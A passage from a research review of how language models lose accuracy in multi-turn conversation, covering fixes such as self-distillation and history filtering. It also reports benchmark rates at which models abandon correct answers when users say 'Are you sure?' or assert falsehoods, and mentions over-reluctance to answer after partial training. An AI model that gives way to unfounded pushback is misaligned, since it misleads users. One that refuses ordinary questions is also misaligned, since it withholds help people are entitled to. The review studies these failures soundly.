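4. At the last turn, both copies assign probabilities to each successive word of the teacher's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

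The early training alone made models too reluctant to answer. After both stages, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters performed 92% to 100% as well on mathematics in conversation as they did with a single message. Before training, each had performed at least 31% worse in conversation. A little more training also closed most of the gap on database and tool tasks. Neither copy had information about a particular user's habits, which is evidence against the claim that the gap comes from missing information about the user.

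Other training methods help too, though the results aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, rewarded both correct answers and justified abstentions, and raised performance in conversation from 62.6% to 75.1%. *You Changed Your Mind* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) extends self-distillation to conversations where the user changes their mind, by giving the teacher the version of the task the user settled on. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.8 points across four models.

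None of these studies tried self-distillation on factual recall, where its gains would be limited because the teacher is the same model answering the question alone. If the model doesn't know the documents for Northern Ireland, self-distillation can't teach it them. Filtering the history takes less compute. In KnowMT-Bench, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 22.9 when questions were asked alone and 22.1 in conversation. It scored 24.1 when it first picked out the useful parts of the history and answered from those. Telling it to rely mainly on its own knowledge didn't raise the score.

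### When the user disputes a correct answer

So far the user in these tests has been cooperative, but real users also object to answers. A test made of single questions can't show how a model responds to objections. If a model correctly says that Thierry Henry played for France and the user writes "Are you sure?", the model should keep its answer, because the message contains no evidence against it.

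Models sometimes abandon correct answers when users challenge them. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed between 4% and 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" When the user asserted something false, they abandoned between 13% and 27.5% of their initially correct judgments. OpenAI's o3 was the best of the reasoning models when nobody objected, but it still gave way in 18% of trials. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after "Are you sure?", but the tasks and models differ too much to treat the two figures as a trend.

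*Not One Belief* (2026) found that, for short factual answers, a challenge containing no new information could turn a right answer into a wrong one, but that challenging a wrong answer or repeating the question did not correct it. A user who doubts every reply would therefore lower the model's accuracy overall. When the user suggested a different answer, the suggestion accounted for almost all of the effect, whatever else the message contained.

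The newest models differ widely in how often they give way under pressure. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gives a model a student's correct solution to a problem in statics, the study of forces in structures that don't move, along with a message from the student insisting that the solution is wrong. Commercial models rejected the correct solution on 12.4% of the problems they had solved themselves. The rate was 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. The disputed work is the student's, and the task is calculation, not recall. But the comparison with the problems each model had solved is another paired design, so it separates giving way under pressure from not knowing the answer.

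A low rate of giving way to users doesn't by itself show that a model is good, because a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly. A fair test also needs conversations in which the model is wrong and the user corrects it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* adds that counting only changed answers misses how a model responds, since a model that apologises and one that explains its evidence can both keep the same answer.
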